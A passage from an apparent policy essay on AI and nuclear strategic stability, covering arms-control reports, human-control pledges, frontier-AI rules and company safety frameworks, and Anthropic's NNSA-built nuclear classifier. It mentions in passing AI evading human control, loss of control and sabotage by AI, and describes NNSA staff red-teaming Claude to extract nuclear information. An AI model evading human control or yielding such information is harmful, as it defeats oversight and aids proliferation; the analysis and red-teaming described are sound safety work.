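- It might join the race in military AI and lower its safety standards to keep up.
- It might build more or newer nuclear weapons.
- It might drop a reassuring policy, such as no first use.
- It might put its weapons on higher alert.
- It might automate its retaliation, as the Soviet Union had tried to do with Perimetr.

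The finding is plausible because nuclear forces last a long time. A navy that orders a missile submarine today has to guess what sensors its rivals will have in thirty years. A government may pay for a second kind of weapon as insurance even if it sees only a small chance that submarines will become easy to find. Its rival will see the new weapon without knowing why it was built.

Boulanin and colleagues had little direct evidence, though, and relied on workshop discussions and the history of earlier weapons. They could point to a Russian debate about using nuclear weapons to offset the American lead in advanced conventional technology, but AI was only one part of that lead. Workshop participants thought fear of AI would make a country raise its alert level only if relations were already getting much worse. The report reached the same conclusion about nuclear use in general, and treated political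 tension and poor communication as at least as important as AI.

Boulanin and colleagues expected that turning the latest AI into military capability would take many years, if not decades, a forecast that has held up poorly. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission of analysing large streams of data, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* by the Arms Control Association (2026), an American advocacy group. This does not mean that AI controls any weapon, but it suggests that the period in which states could only imagine one another's military AI was shorter than SIPRI had expected.

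### SIPRI's recommendations

The 2020 report recommended four kinds of action, which states could take in any order:

- Give officials, companies and the public a realistic picture of the danger.
- Be more open about national AI strategies, military uses of AI and any role for AI in nuclear forces.
- Work together on shared problems, such as testing AI systems and using AI to verify treaties.
- Agree on concrete limits to AI in the nuclear sphere.

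The most useful recommendations are technical. Early warning systems should stay separate from the systems that launch weapons, with people as the only link between them. No government should decide to launch based on a single source. Warning systems should use different kinds of sensors, and algorithms trained on different data, so they are less likely to make the same mistake.

These rules reduce false alarms but raise the chance of missing a real attack, a trade-off that some states will like less than others. Suppose that each of two warning systems has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm on a given day and a 95 per cent chance of detecting a real attack, and that their errors are unrelated. If leaders believe a warning only when both systems agree, the chance of a false alarm falls to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of missing a real attack roughly doubles, from 5 to about 10 per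 cent. A country with secure submarines can easily accept that, but one that already fears missing a disarming strike will find it harder.

The report also favoured no-first-use policies for all nuclear states and lower alert levels for Russian and American missiles, but admitted that neither was likely soon. Some workshop participants, notably Russians and Americans, disagreed that no first use would help.

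A ban on fully automated nuclear command had the widest support of any limit. Everyone at the workshops disliked the idea of such a system because they thought it immoral and because it could start a war by mistake. But inspectors would have to read the code to confirm that a country had complied, and no nuclear state is likely to let them. Boulanin and colleagues therefore suggested that the ban might have to go unverified, like the 1972 treaty on biological weapons.

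They also suggested that states could reduce the danger of forces being found by agreeing not to send autonomous surveillance platforms into certain areas, or by limiting how long the platforms operate there. The idea gets one sentence in the chapter on possible policies and does not appear in the final recommendations or in the report's chart of risk reduction measures, which are mostly about testing, transparency, warning systems and human control.

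### Advice from existential-risk research

One chapter of Boulanin's volume came from a different community, which studies threats to humanity's survival. Shahar Avin, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote it with the political scientist S. M. Amadae after a workshop there in September 2018. *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (Avin and Amadae, 2019) starts from the fact that nuclear war is one of the best-known ways technology might cause a global catastrophe.

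Arms control researchers shifted their attention from missiles and launch systems, which already had good security, to the computers and people around them. These include satellites that relay images, simulators that test war plans, logistics networks, contractors and even the news that officials read. Armed forces are more likely to introduce machine learning in these areas than in the launch system itself, and they guard these areas less carefully. An attacker may not know that a satellite or network has a nuclear role, so the victim may see what was meant as a conventional cyberattack as an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

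Avin and Amadae described two campaigns a country might run against a rival. In one, it uses machine learning to sort through procurement records to find out which software the rival's nuclear forces use, searches the code for flaws, and disguises its attack as ordinary network traffic. In the other, it tries to weaken the rival's nuclear forces by changing people's minds. It might show cautious voters evidence of past nuclear accidents, emphasize to voters who want a smaller government how much the forces cost, and send promising recruits other job offers. Both kinds of campaign are older than AI, but AI makes them cheaper and harder to trace.

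They doubted that threats of retaliation would stop this, because deterrence has a poor record against spying and other covert action, and it is hard to know who is behind a cyberattack. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review had suggested that nuclear weapons might deter such attacks. They thought this added another way for a false alarm to end in disaster.

They advised countries to keep autonomy and machine learning out of nuclear command and the surveillance that supports it, and to agree not to attack each other's nuclear systems or staff. They also wanted rivals to share their computer security methods. The United States, for example, could lose more than anyone if Russia's nuclear command system malfunctioned, so it has an interest in that system being secure.

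The chapter is mostly about damage to a country's own systems and has little about a rival's ability to find weapons. A government that kept machine learning out of nuclear surveillance would also be worse at tracking launchers. But Avin and Amadae argued for keeping it out because they considered it unsafe for its owner. That argument weakens as the technology becomes more reliable, and reliable tracking is what Li Xiang feared.

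### The promise to keep humans in control

In a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep human control of actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use their nuclear weapons. This promise could apply to warning systems and intelligence analysis as well as to the order to fire.

The United States used almost the same words in February 2023, when it published a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and invited other states to join. It published a revised version that November, and dozens of states endorsed it. The revision kept general principles on testing, training and accountability but dropped the nuclear clause, so states could endorse it without promising anything specific about nuclear weapons.

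The best-known promise came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was China's first such joint statement with the United States, but its wording was narrower than the wording used in 2022.

| Date | States | What should stay under human control |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States | Actions critical to informing or executing a decision to use nuclear weapons |
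| February 2023 | The United States, inviting others to join | The same |
| November 2023 | The United States and other endorsing states | No specific nuclear commitment |
| November 2024 | China and the United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

The word "informing" in the 2022 promise makes a practical difference. If Soviet leaders had read VRYAN's assessments and then decided for themselves when to strike, they would have kept the 2024 promise. Under the 2022 promise, someone could at least have asked how much control people had over the assessments.

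SIPRI argued in 2020 that the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, was the only UN forum likely to produce a result. Five years later the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons. More than a hundred states voted for it, but those voting against included nuclear-armed states, which would have to follow any rules on the subject. Such resolutions can shape what states regard as acceptable but don't bind them.

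SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) reports that there is broad agreement on keeping human control, but that states have not agreed on how to define it or put it into practice. One government might be satisfied with a president who approves a machine's recommendation, while another might want people to check the evidence behind it, which takes time that a government under attack may not have.

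### Arms control after New START

The older system of nuclear arms control broke down during the same period. New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. In May the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty became the third in a row to end without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. Perry World House (2026), a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the end of New START mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American doubts that the US arsenal was large enough to deal with China's build-up.

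People who wanted progress therefore looked for smaller steps. In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome against the reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, who spoke at the laureates' assembly that month, set out a programme in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He considers the human-control principle necessary but insufficient, and wants the main nuclear states to make it a formal and preferably binding commitment. He says they could also discuss automated "firebreaks" to stop an AI system from taking actions that lead towards nuclear escalation, move away from plans for prompt retaliation, and declare that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack.

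This last step would do more for crisis stability than the firebreaks, because a hurried leader could still follow a machine's bad advice even if the machine couldn't act on its own. But a country can safely wait before retaliating only if enough of its weapons will survive, which again depends on whether the enemy can find them.

Fail-safe reviews require less from an opponent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, describes them as independent, periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams of NTI argues that AI has undermined some of the assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that engineers can test a system thoroughly and then expect it to behave as designed. Williams also doubts that human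 control means much if leaders depend on AI to understand a crisis, or have so little time that they must trust it.

A government can carry out a review alone and keep the findings secret, which makes reviews the easiest of the current proposals to adopt. Syed Ali Zia Jaffery suggests that they could also serve as a confidence-building measure between rivals, because they make nuclear forces more resilient and could make states more open. His essay appears in *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Risks*, a collection from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a Seoul-based group of former officials and experts. Resilience and openness are in some tension, because a government will least want to share a review that finds a serious weakness, and a reassuring summary without details may convince nobody.

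China's position will matter more as it builds up its forces. Jiang Tianjiao, who warned in 2019 against exaggerating AI, returned to the subject in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2026). According to APLN's summary, Jiang argues that a 2025 Chinese white paper marked a more active interest in governing AI, space and cyber technologies together, and urges China and the United States to cooperate.

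In 2026 Perry World House launched a project to find measures that Beijing and Washington might both accept. It argued that AI may be easier to negotiate about than nuclear weapons, since concern about AI has already led to modest agreements while the traditional treaties were failing. It answered the objection that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last by arguing that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement would stay relevant for years. That argument is reasonable for nuclear command, where officers are cautious, but less convincing for intelligence analysis, which is used to find launchers and in which US Strategic Command has already adopted AI.

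### Would any of this stop a rival finding the launchers?

In the earlier example, A learned to track B's launchers, and the level of suspicion at which A would strike fell from 0.85 to 0.18. If both leaders now promise to make every nuclear decision themselves, and keep their word, that level stays at 0.18, because the promise doesn't make B's launchers any safer. A's leader still has the same reason to strike first, and B still has the same reason to be afraid. The promise may, however, prevent a war that starts with a malfunction, and may keep B from automating its retaliation out of fear.

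Fail-safe reviews and firebreaks are worthwhile because they make a country's own systems more reliable, but neither removes that country's ability to destroy its neighbour's missiles.

A measure that addressed the problem directly would have to make the weapons harder to find or harder to reach. RAND's proposal to keep certain weapons away from mobile launchers would make the launchers harder to reach. SIPRI's idea of closing areas to autonomous surveillance would make them harder to find, and it could work without hiding them all the time, because an attacker needs a recent position. On the assumptions used earlier, an attacker would need at least three warheads per launcher ten minutes after the last sighting, and at least 100 after an hour. Rivals could therefore keep most of their sensors and still protect each other's launchers by guaranteeing regular gaps in surveillance, if the launchers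 moved unpredictably during the gaps.

But drones are only part of the surveillance. A country already has the right to keep foreign drones out of its own airspace, so a closed area would add most protection at sea and near borders. It has no right to stop satellites from passing overhead, and rivals need satellites to check that treaties are working. New START forbade each side to interfere with the other's verification satellites, and the START treaty of 1991 required Russia to base its road-mobile launchers in small areas, partly so that inspectors and satellites could count them. In Saalman's volume, Nishida Michiru of Japan also noted that the sensors that make verification possible can help an attacker. An agreement might allow enough images to count launchers once a month but not enough to follow one for an afternoon. However, an inspector on the ground could not easily tell whether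 a satellite was counting launchers or following one.

Submarines are the only case in which a state has clearly asked for this kind of protection. During the Cold War, Soviet negotiators proposed areas of sea where neither side would hunt the other's missile submarines, and the United States refused. Such areas work only if both sides respect them, and violations would be hard to detect because the hunters are themselves hidden. In Stefanick's example, the hunters had a 62 per cent chance of finding a missile submarine within 60 days. If the submarine stayed in a safe area a quarter the size of the original search area and the hunters broke the agreement, their chance would rise to about 98 per cent.

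A narrower rule that kept uncrewed submarine hunters out of a few named passages might be easier to enforce, because a coastal state has some chance of noticing a violation there. Boulanin and colleagues thought uncrewed vessels were unlikely to find submarines in the open ocean but could monitor the straits and other narrow waters that some submarines have to cross to reach their patrol areas. Such monitoring is a bigger concern for China, France, India and the United Kingdom, which have few missile submarines, than for Russia or the United States. States that agreed to the rule would still have to decide what to do about ordinary warships and fixed microphones, which can monitor the same waters.

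A cap on warheads also helps to protect mobile launchers, even if it doesn't mention sensors. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. If it takes at least 14 warheads to cover one launcher, as it would after 22 minutes, an attacker using all 1,550 could cover at most 110 launchers. If faster analysis cuts the time to ten minutes, three warheads are enough and the same arsenal could cover 516. Better tracking therefore makes any given cap less protective, so a new treaty would need a lower cap to protect launchers as well as New START did. New START also limited the number of launchers, which gives an attacker fewer targets, as Lieber and Press had pointed out.

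None of the government statements on human control includes limits like these. Li Xiang made the more modest request that the United States and China exchange information about AI in strategic weapons and recognise that each is vulnerable to the other. This would leave American sensors in place and mainly affect what China believes the United States wants to do with them. If Chinese leaders thought an attack less likely, an ambiguous warning would be less dangerous. But such assurances are easy to withdraw, and Chinese leaders would trust them least in a crisis.

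The United States had little reason to refuse the 2024 promise, since it did not plan to let a machine launch its missiles. Limits on surveillance or submarine hunting would require it to give up a military advantage, and it would probably want something in return. China might offer to limit its new silos, and Russia, whose launchers are also at risk, might offer to limit Poseidon.

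## How nuclear risk appears in frontier AI rules, 2021 to 2026

While diplomats discussed who should control a nuclear launch, separate rules developed for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2021 researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, policy came to focus on testing and regulating individual models of this kind. Dafoe's 2018 research agenda had listed nuclear war among the main catastrophic risks, but the newer documents mention nuclear weapons, if at all, mostly in connection with weapons uplift. Weapons uplift is the help an AI model gives someone trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.

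### A definition built around models

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed safety standards, reporting requirements and possibly licences for companies that develop frontier AI. They were concerned with models that could threaten public safety "via misuse or accident", two categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had called incomplete in 2019. Their examples were models that could help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, spread persuasive disinformation, carry out cyberattacks or evade human control. They mentioned nuclear technology only as a diplomatic precedent for how countries that lead in AI might subsidise access for others in return for help in controlling the spread of AI.

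The definition leaves out narrow models, however dangerous they are. Researchers had used a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules, and it found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws should cover such systems. A program that identifies missile launchers in satellite images is also narrow, so it would fall outside their rules.

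The paper gives three reasons for regulating frontier AI: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, users can get around safeguards, and models spread quickly to people who will misuse them. These reasons would fit poorly if an air force used a model to find launchers, even if the model were general-purpose. The air force wants the capability, has no safeguard to get around, and will try to keep the model to itself.

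The people involved in the paper knew about structural risk. Jess Whittlestone, one of its six lead authors, had co-written the 2022 post that tried to clarify the idea. Avin, who had written about nuclear weapons for SIPRI, contributed, and Dafoe gave feedback. The paper warns that understanding a model's capabilities is not enough, because risk also depends on "wider systems of institutions and incentives". But the standards it proposes are mainly for testing a model and deciding whether to release it.

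### Summits and laws

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on frontier AI at Bletchley Park in England. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states signed, including the United States and China. The Bletchley Declaration names misuse and loss of control as the main dangers and expresses particular concern about "cybersecurity and biotechnology", but it doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

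An executive order that Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023 covered models that could make it much easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required the Department of Energy to develop tests for nuclear and other threats. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, without listing those risks. A statement by ministers the next day gave chemical and biological weapons as examples, but not nuclear weapons.

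The EU AI Act, adopted the same year, includes CBRN weapons among the risks of general-purpose models because AI could lower the barriers to developing them. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess their most powerful models for four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A 2025 California law covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. The law may therefore also omit risks that companies leave out because they can't address them.

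The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a similar scope. Its chapters on risk cover criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, and effects on jobs and human autonomy. None of these chapters is about nuclear weapons or relations between nuclear powers.

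### What the rules leave to the military

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to its preamble, defence is the responsibility of member states, and international law is a better framework for regulating military AI. Biden's order left military AI to a separate memorandum. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not cover national defence, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly limited its new scientific panel on AI to non-military matters.

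These exclusions mean that the rules don't cover defence ministries using AI lawfully and successfully, which much of the research of 2017 to 2020 was about. The exclusions are easy to defend, because California can't regulate the Pentagon and a European inspector would be unlikely to see classified targeting software.

The boundary between civilian and military AI is also becoming less clear. Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each for military uses of their models. The EU Act still applies to a model that a company sells to both civilians and soldiers. However, its tests assess harm that the model or its users might cause, so they could miss the risk that an army's success with the model frightens a rival.

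The framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum in October 2024 prohibited US agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the diplomatic pledges, it put no limit on using AI to find a rival's launchers.

### Company frameworks

AI companies publish policies on how they will handle severe risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, compares the policies of 12 companies. Most set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards.

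Nuclear weapons have become less prominent in some of these policies. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked all CBRN threats. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company moved nuclear and radiological threats to a "research category" for risks that could be severe but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. One criterion is that the risk must be measurable.

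OpenAI (2026) then published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with California's law and the EU code. This document, written for regulators, covers all CBRN risks and so includes nuclear weapons again. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic has made a similar change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had thresholds for CBRN weapons, including one for models that could substantially help a moderately well-funded state programme. The weapons thresholds in the 2026 version name only chemical and biological weapons. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* listed CBRN weapons under misuse in September 2025, and the latest version (2026) also deals with severe risks from a model's capabilities.

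The case for putting biology first is reasonable. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that biological weapons are easier to start making, can spread by contagion and are hard to defend against. A nuclear weapon also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply. But these arguments compare how much AI could help someone make each kind of weapon, and have no bearing on states that already have nuclear weapons.

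| Document | Nuclear weapons | Main concern | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | A diplomatic precedent | "misuse or accident" | No exclusion |
| US executive order, 2023 | Part of CBRN | Weapons uplift, cyberattacks, evading control | Left to a separate memorandum |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No mention | Misuse and loss of control, especially in "cybersecurity and biotechnology" | No exclusion |
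| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | No mention | "severe risks", without a list | No exclusion |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Part of CBRN | Weapons uplift, among other risks | Excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Part of CBRN | Weapons uplift, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Applies within the limits of the Act |
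| OpenAI, 2025 | A research category | Severe harm from a model's capabilities | No exclusion |
| Google, 2025 and 2026 | Part of CBRN | Misuse, misalignment, AI that speeds up AI research | No exclusion |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | No chapter | Misuse, malfunctions, wider social effects | A review that sets no rules |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Absent from the weapons thresholds | Chemical and biological uplift, sabotage by AI, automated research | No exclusion |

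### The text closest to strategic stability

No document in the table sets a rule or threshold for the security of second-strike forces. Anthropic's policy comes closest, because one of its thresholds concerns AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields, such as weapons development, where fast progress might cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Such a disruption resembles the shift in power that Dafoe described in 2018, in which a state attacks because it expects to be much weaker later. The threshold could also cover the loss of a second-strike capability if automated research produced much better sensors.

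For now, though, Anthropic evaluates models against this threshold only for research on AI itself, partly because that is easier to assess than other fields. The policy also recommends that access to a model should not make any user, including one backed by a powerful state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A broad reading of this could cover a government planning a first strike. But the suggested measures target people who trick a model into misbehaving, steal it or abuse their access to it, and a government with a contract may not need to do any of these.

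The policy applies structural reasoning more fully to competition between AI companies. Anthropic no longer promises to meet its most ambitious safety standards regardless of what its competitors do, because if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to delay its work if it has clear evidence that it is significantly ahead, or to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that theirs is good. These promises depend on what Anthropic can find out about its competitors, and getting such information is a familiar difficulty in arms control.

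### Google DeepMind sets structural risk aside

The Google DeepMind paper discusses structural risk more openly than the rules do. Dafoe co-wrote it, and it cites his 2019 essay with Zwetsloot. It defines a harm as structural if it comes from the dynamics between several people, organisations or AI systems, and nobody could have prevented it "simply by changing one person's behaviour" or by fixing one AI system. This is close to the essay's one-agent test. The paper adds that no person or AI intends the harm, and that its causes develop slowly enough to leave plenty of time, in principle, to counteract them.

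A launcher-tracking programme meets the definition's condition about time while a state is building it, but once a crisis begins, leaders may have only minutes. The definition therefore fits the long build-up to a nuclear crisis better than the crisis itself. The best time to act on the risk is during that build-up, years before anyone feels in danger.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* then puts structural risks "out of scope" because each tends to need its own solution, many require new norms or institutions, and an AI developer is poorly placed to provide these. These reasons fit the nuclear problem, since Google DeepMind can't negotiate limits on submarine hunting. The paper also acknowledges that governance matters at least as much as technical work.

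Its examples of structural risk include people withdrawing into relationships with AI companions and humanity gradually losing control of politics and the economy. The example closest to strategic stability is AI that favours attackers by making it easier to deny responsibility for an attack. The list doesn't include the loss of second-strike forces, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe had called the clearest case.

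The paper discusses nuclear weapons under misuse and under mistakes, its category for harm that an AI system causes without realising it. To prevent mistakes, it suggests keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, and cites the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control. It also warns that competition could lead armed forces to use AI despite the risks. Such competition is a structural cause, but the paper discusses it under mistakes because the last step before the harm is an error by an AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had criticised this habit of classifying harm by its last step.

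### Anthropic and the US nuclear weapons agency

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American nuclear weapons, treats nuclear risk as the possibility that a model will share sensitive information about those weapons. The partnership began in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) places it within a wider government effort, including the October 2024 memorandum, which called for AI safety tests in classified settings. A company needs this help because much of what makes an answer about nuclear weapons dangerous is secret, so its own staff may not recognise a dangerous answer.

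Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company turned a list of warning signs from NNSA into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. NNSA staff first spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then shared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to use it. To test the classifier without revealing users' conversations or nuclear secrets, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, and NNSA checked that the results were right.

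The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms and classified 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning. The share is far lower in real conversations. If ten in a million sought help with a nuclear weapon, and the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand, a rate the test was too small to rule out, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case it caught.

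That ratio is about as bad as the one for launcher-recognition software, but a false alarm about a conversation leads only to a second review. When news from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, Anthropic's classifier flagged some harmless conversations. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as discussions of current events.

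Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the aim as distinguishing a scientist who asks about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* likewise presents the work as an assessment of "nuclear proliferation risks". NNSA's warning signs are meant to avoid flagging ordinary discussion of nuclear policy. A question about how many Chinese launchers would survive an American attack would presumably count as policy, and it should, because flagging it would hinder researchers trying to prevent such an attack.

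Anthropic's partnership with NNSA is useful but may not last. In 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, and Salem noted that this could affect the partnership.

### Why a test of a model can't measure a rival's fear

An uplift test compares what people can do with and without a model. If 5 of 100 volunteers complete a difficult laboratory task using only the internet, and 20 of another 100 complete it with the model's help, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Nobody can ethically test whether an amateur could build a real weapon, so developers use safer tasks or exam questions instead. These substitutes are imperfect, but the developer has the model, the people and the task, and can repeat the test whenever the model changes.

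The danger to strategic stability depends on what state B thinks would happen to its submarines and launchers if state A attacked. That belief depends on A's sensors and weapons, B's decoys, and what B's intelligence services have learned. Suppose a model recognises 99 per cent of launchers in test photographs. If A's satellites pass over every four hours, B's launchers can move far away between photographs. If A also has drones overhead, B may have good reason to panic, even though the model is the same.

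Conversely, B may fear a tracker that doesn't work, as in the earlier example. A test showing it was useless would reassure B only if B saw the results and trusted them. A would have little reason to share them, and B might suspect that A had rigged the test. Google DeepMind's researchers recognise part of this problem when they write that examining a model can be enough to assess misalignment, but that assessing structural risks requires looking at "the broader deployment context". For nuclear stability, that context includes what a foreign government believes.

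The usual safeguards don't suit this risk either. If a model scores too high on an uplift test, the developer can train it to refuse certain requests, restrict it to vetted users or protect it better from theft. But a military that tracks launchers may well be a vetted user, and protecting the model from theft helps that military keep its advantage. A company could refuse to sell its model for this purpose, but it wouldn't need a capability test to decide that.

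Evaluations could still answer part of the question. Researchers could measure how well an AI model distinguishes launchers from decoys, how much it improves the detection of faint sounds underwater, or, as Payne did, what it advises in a simulated crisis with a deadline. They could then put the first two results into a model of a whole attack, such as Wu's, to estimate how many of B's weapons would survive with and without AI, and so how vulnerable B's forces are. To learn how vulnerable B thinks its forces are, researchers would have to talk to its officials and experts, as SIPRI tried to do, or watch what it builds.

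## Why the research stayed mostly in arms control

AI governance researchers knew about the nuclear argument. Dafoe and Zwetsloot were familiar with the work of RAND and of Lieber and Press, and in 2019 they used nuclear stability as their clearest example of structural risk. But the rules for frontier AI did not cover nuclear stability, and specialists in security and arms control did most of the later work on finding launchers and submarines.

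There are at least five plausible reasons. Rules about AI models may not apply to a risk that no single model causes. Military AI may be too secret to study. Language models may have drawn attention away from sensors. Funding and career paths may have kept arms control and AI governance researchers apart. Or researchers worried about human extinction may have thought nuclear war mattered less. Several could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about what people wrote, funded and worked on.

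### A risk that no single model causes

If rule-makers left out nuclear risk because no model or developer is responsible for it, we would expect them to have left out other risks of that kind too. We would also expect researchers to have kept studying all of these risks, since they don't need a product to regulate.

Rule-makers mostly left out structural risks. The EU's code of practice covers risks that a company can look for in its own model, and Google DeepMind set structural risks aside.

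Researchers, however, were selective in avoiding problems that had no culprit. Many now study "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand over control to AI systems piece by piece until they have little influence left. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats this as one of two main ways of losing control of AI, and notes that the danger doesn't come from any single system.

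The lack of a culprit doesn't rule out regulation either. The same report proposes controls on how institutions use AI, whatever model they use. These controls include stricter approval for riskier uses, independent review and audit logs, and they would cover military decision support and systems close to nuclear weapons. A government could apply similar controls to software that looks for missile launchers. The lack of a culprit therefore explains why rules for models omit the nuclear risk, but not why so few people in AI governance proposed other kinds of rules.

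### Secrecy and autonomous weapons

Secrecy does not explain why researchers stayed away from the nuclear uses of AI, because they did not avoid other secret military uses. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) reports that lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, have received far more public and scholarly attention than any other military use of AI. Diplomats have discussed these weapons at the UN since 2014, and a 2017 survey counted 49 weapon systems already in service that could engage targets this way. Armed forces keep many details of such weapons secret, and the EU AI Act exempts them just as it exempts AI that tracks missile launchers.

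The attention to autonomous weapons is odd, because Maas and colleagues doubt that these weapons could soon cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions. In one estimate they discuss, a small armed drone costs $100. If half the drones fail, killing 100,000 people takes 200,000 of them, and doubling the price to cover delivery brings the total to $40 million. A million deaths would take two million drones and $400 million. A 2019 forecast was that the world would buy only about 2,000 military attack drones in the next decade. The war in Ukraine has made that forecast obsolete, but an attacker would still have to get two million drones to their targets in several regions.

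They consider the combination of AI and nuclear weapons significantly more dangerous than "killer robots", but killer robots interest the public far more than a program that sorts satellite pictures of lorries.

Secrecy also didn't stop Wu, MacDonald or Stefanick from modelling attacks on nuclear forces with publicly available data. Their results are uncertain, though, because secrecy keeps outsiders from knowing how well the United States can already track launchers. The legal exemptions matter more for regulators, who can't inspect a classified system, than for researchers, who can write about it without permission.

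### Language models came later

The neglect of sensors began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a shift of attention to language models does not explain it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, published in September 2022, described misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, as already one of the most discussed topics in research on existential risk. Many of the scenarios discussed assumed AI at least as capable as a human. The paper argued that researchers should also consider weaker systems, including those that already existed. Launcher-recognition software is one of these weaker systems.

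Language models changed later research on AI and nuclear weapons. Payne had them play national leaders, and the Federation of American Scientists limited its 2026 report to general-purpose frontier systems. Fetter, Sankaran and Stefanick continued the work on sensors, but they wrote as specialists in nuclear security. The arrival of chatbots probably widened an existing gap.

### Who paid, and where the researchers went

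The early funding fits the idea that the two fields were separate. In the acknowledgements of their book *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, which reuses their 2017 article, Lieber and Press thank the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the Smith Richardson Foundation, a project on countering weapons of mass destruction, and their universities. The RAND paper was part of *Security 2040* (2018), a project on future threats that also covered 3D printing and the outlook of the millennial generation. RAND's president launched the project, and RAND funded it itself. Neither account mentions a funder that specialises in AI safety.

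By 2026, funders from both fields were paying for studies of AI and nuclear war. The AI Frontiers commentary lists Carnegie, Smith Richardson, Anthropic, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The commentary refers to studies like Payne's, which examine how readily an AI system would use nuclear weapons. Much of the money therefore paid for research on a different question from the one Lieber and Press had asked.

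This research also received much less money. AI Frontiers puts its funding at millions of dollars and that of the wider study of existential risk from AI at multiple billions. Even if that means $20 million and $2 billion, the wider field had a hundred times as much. These are loose totals from a commentary arguing that work on AI and nuclear war gets too much money, so they can't show what any particular funder preferred.

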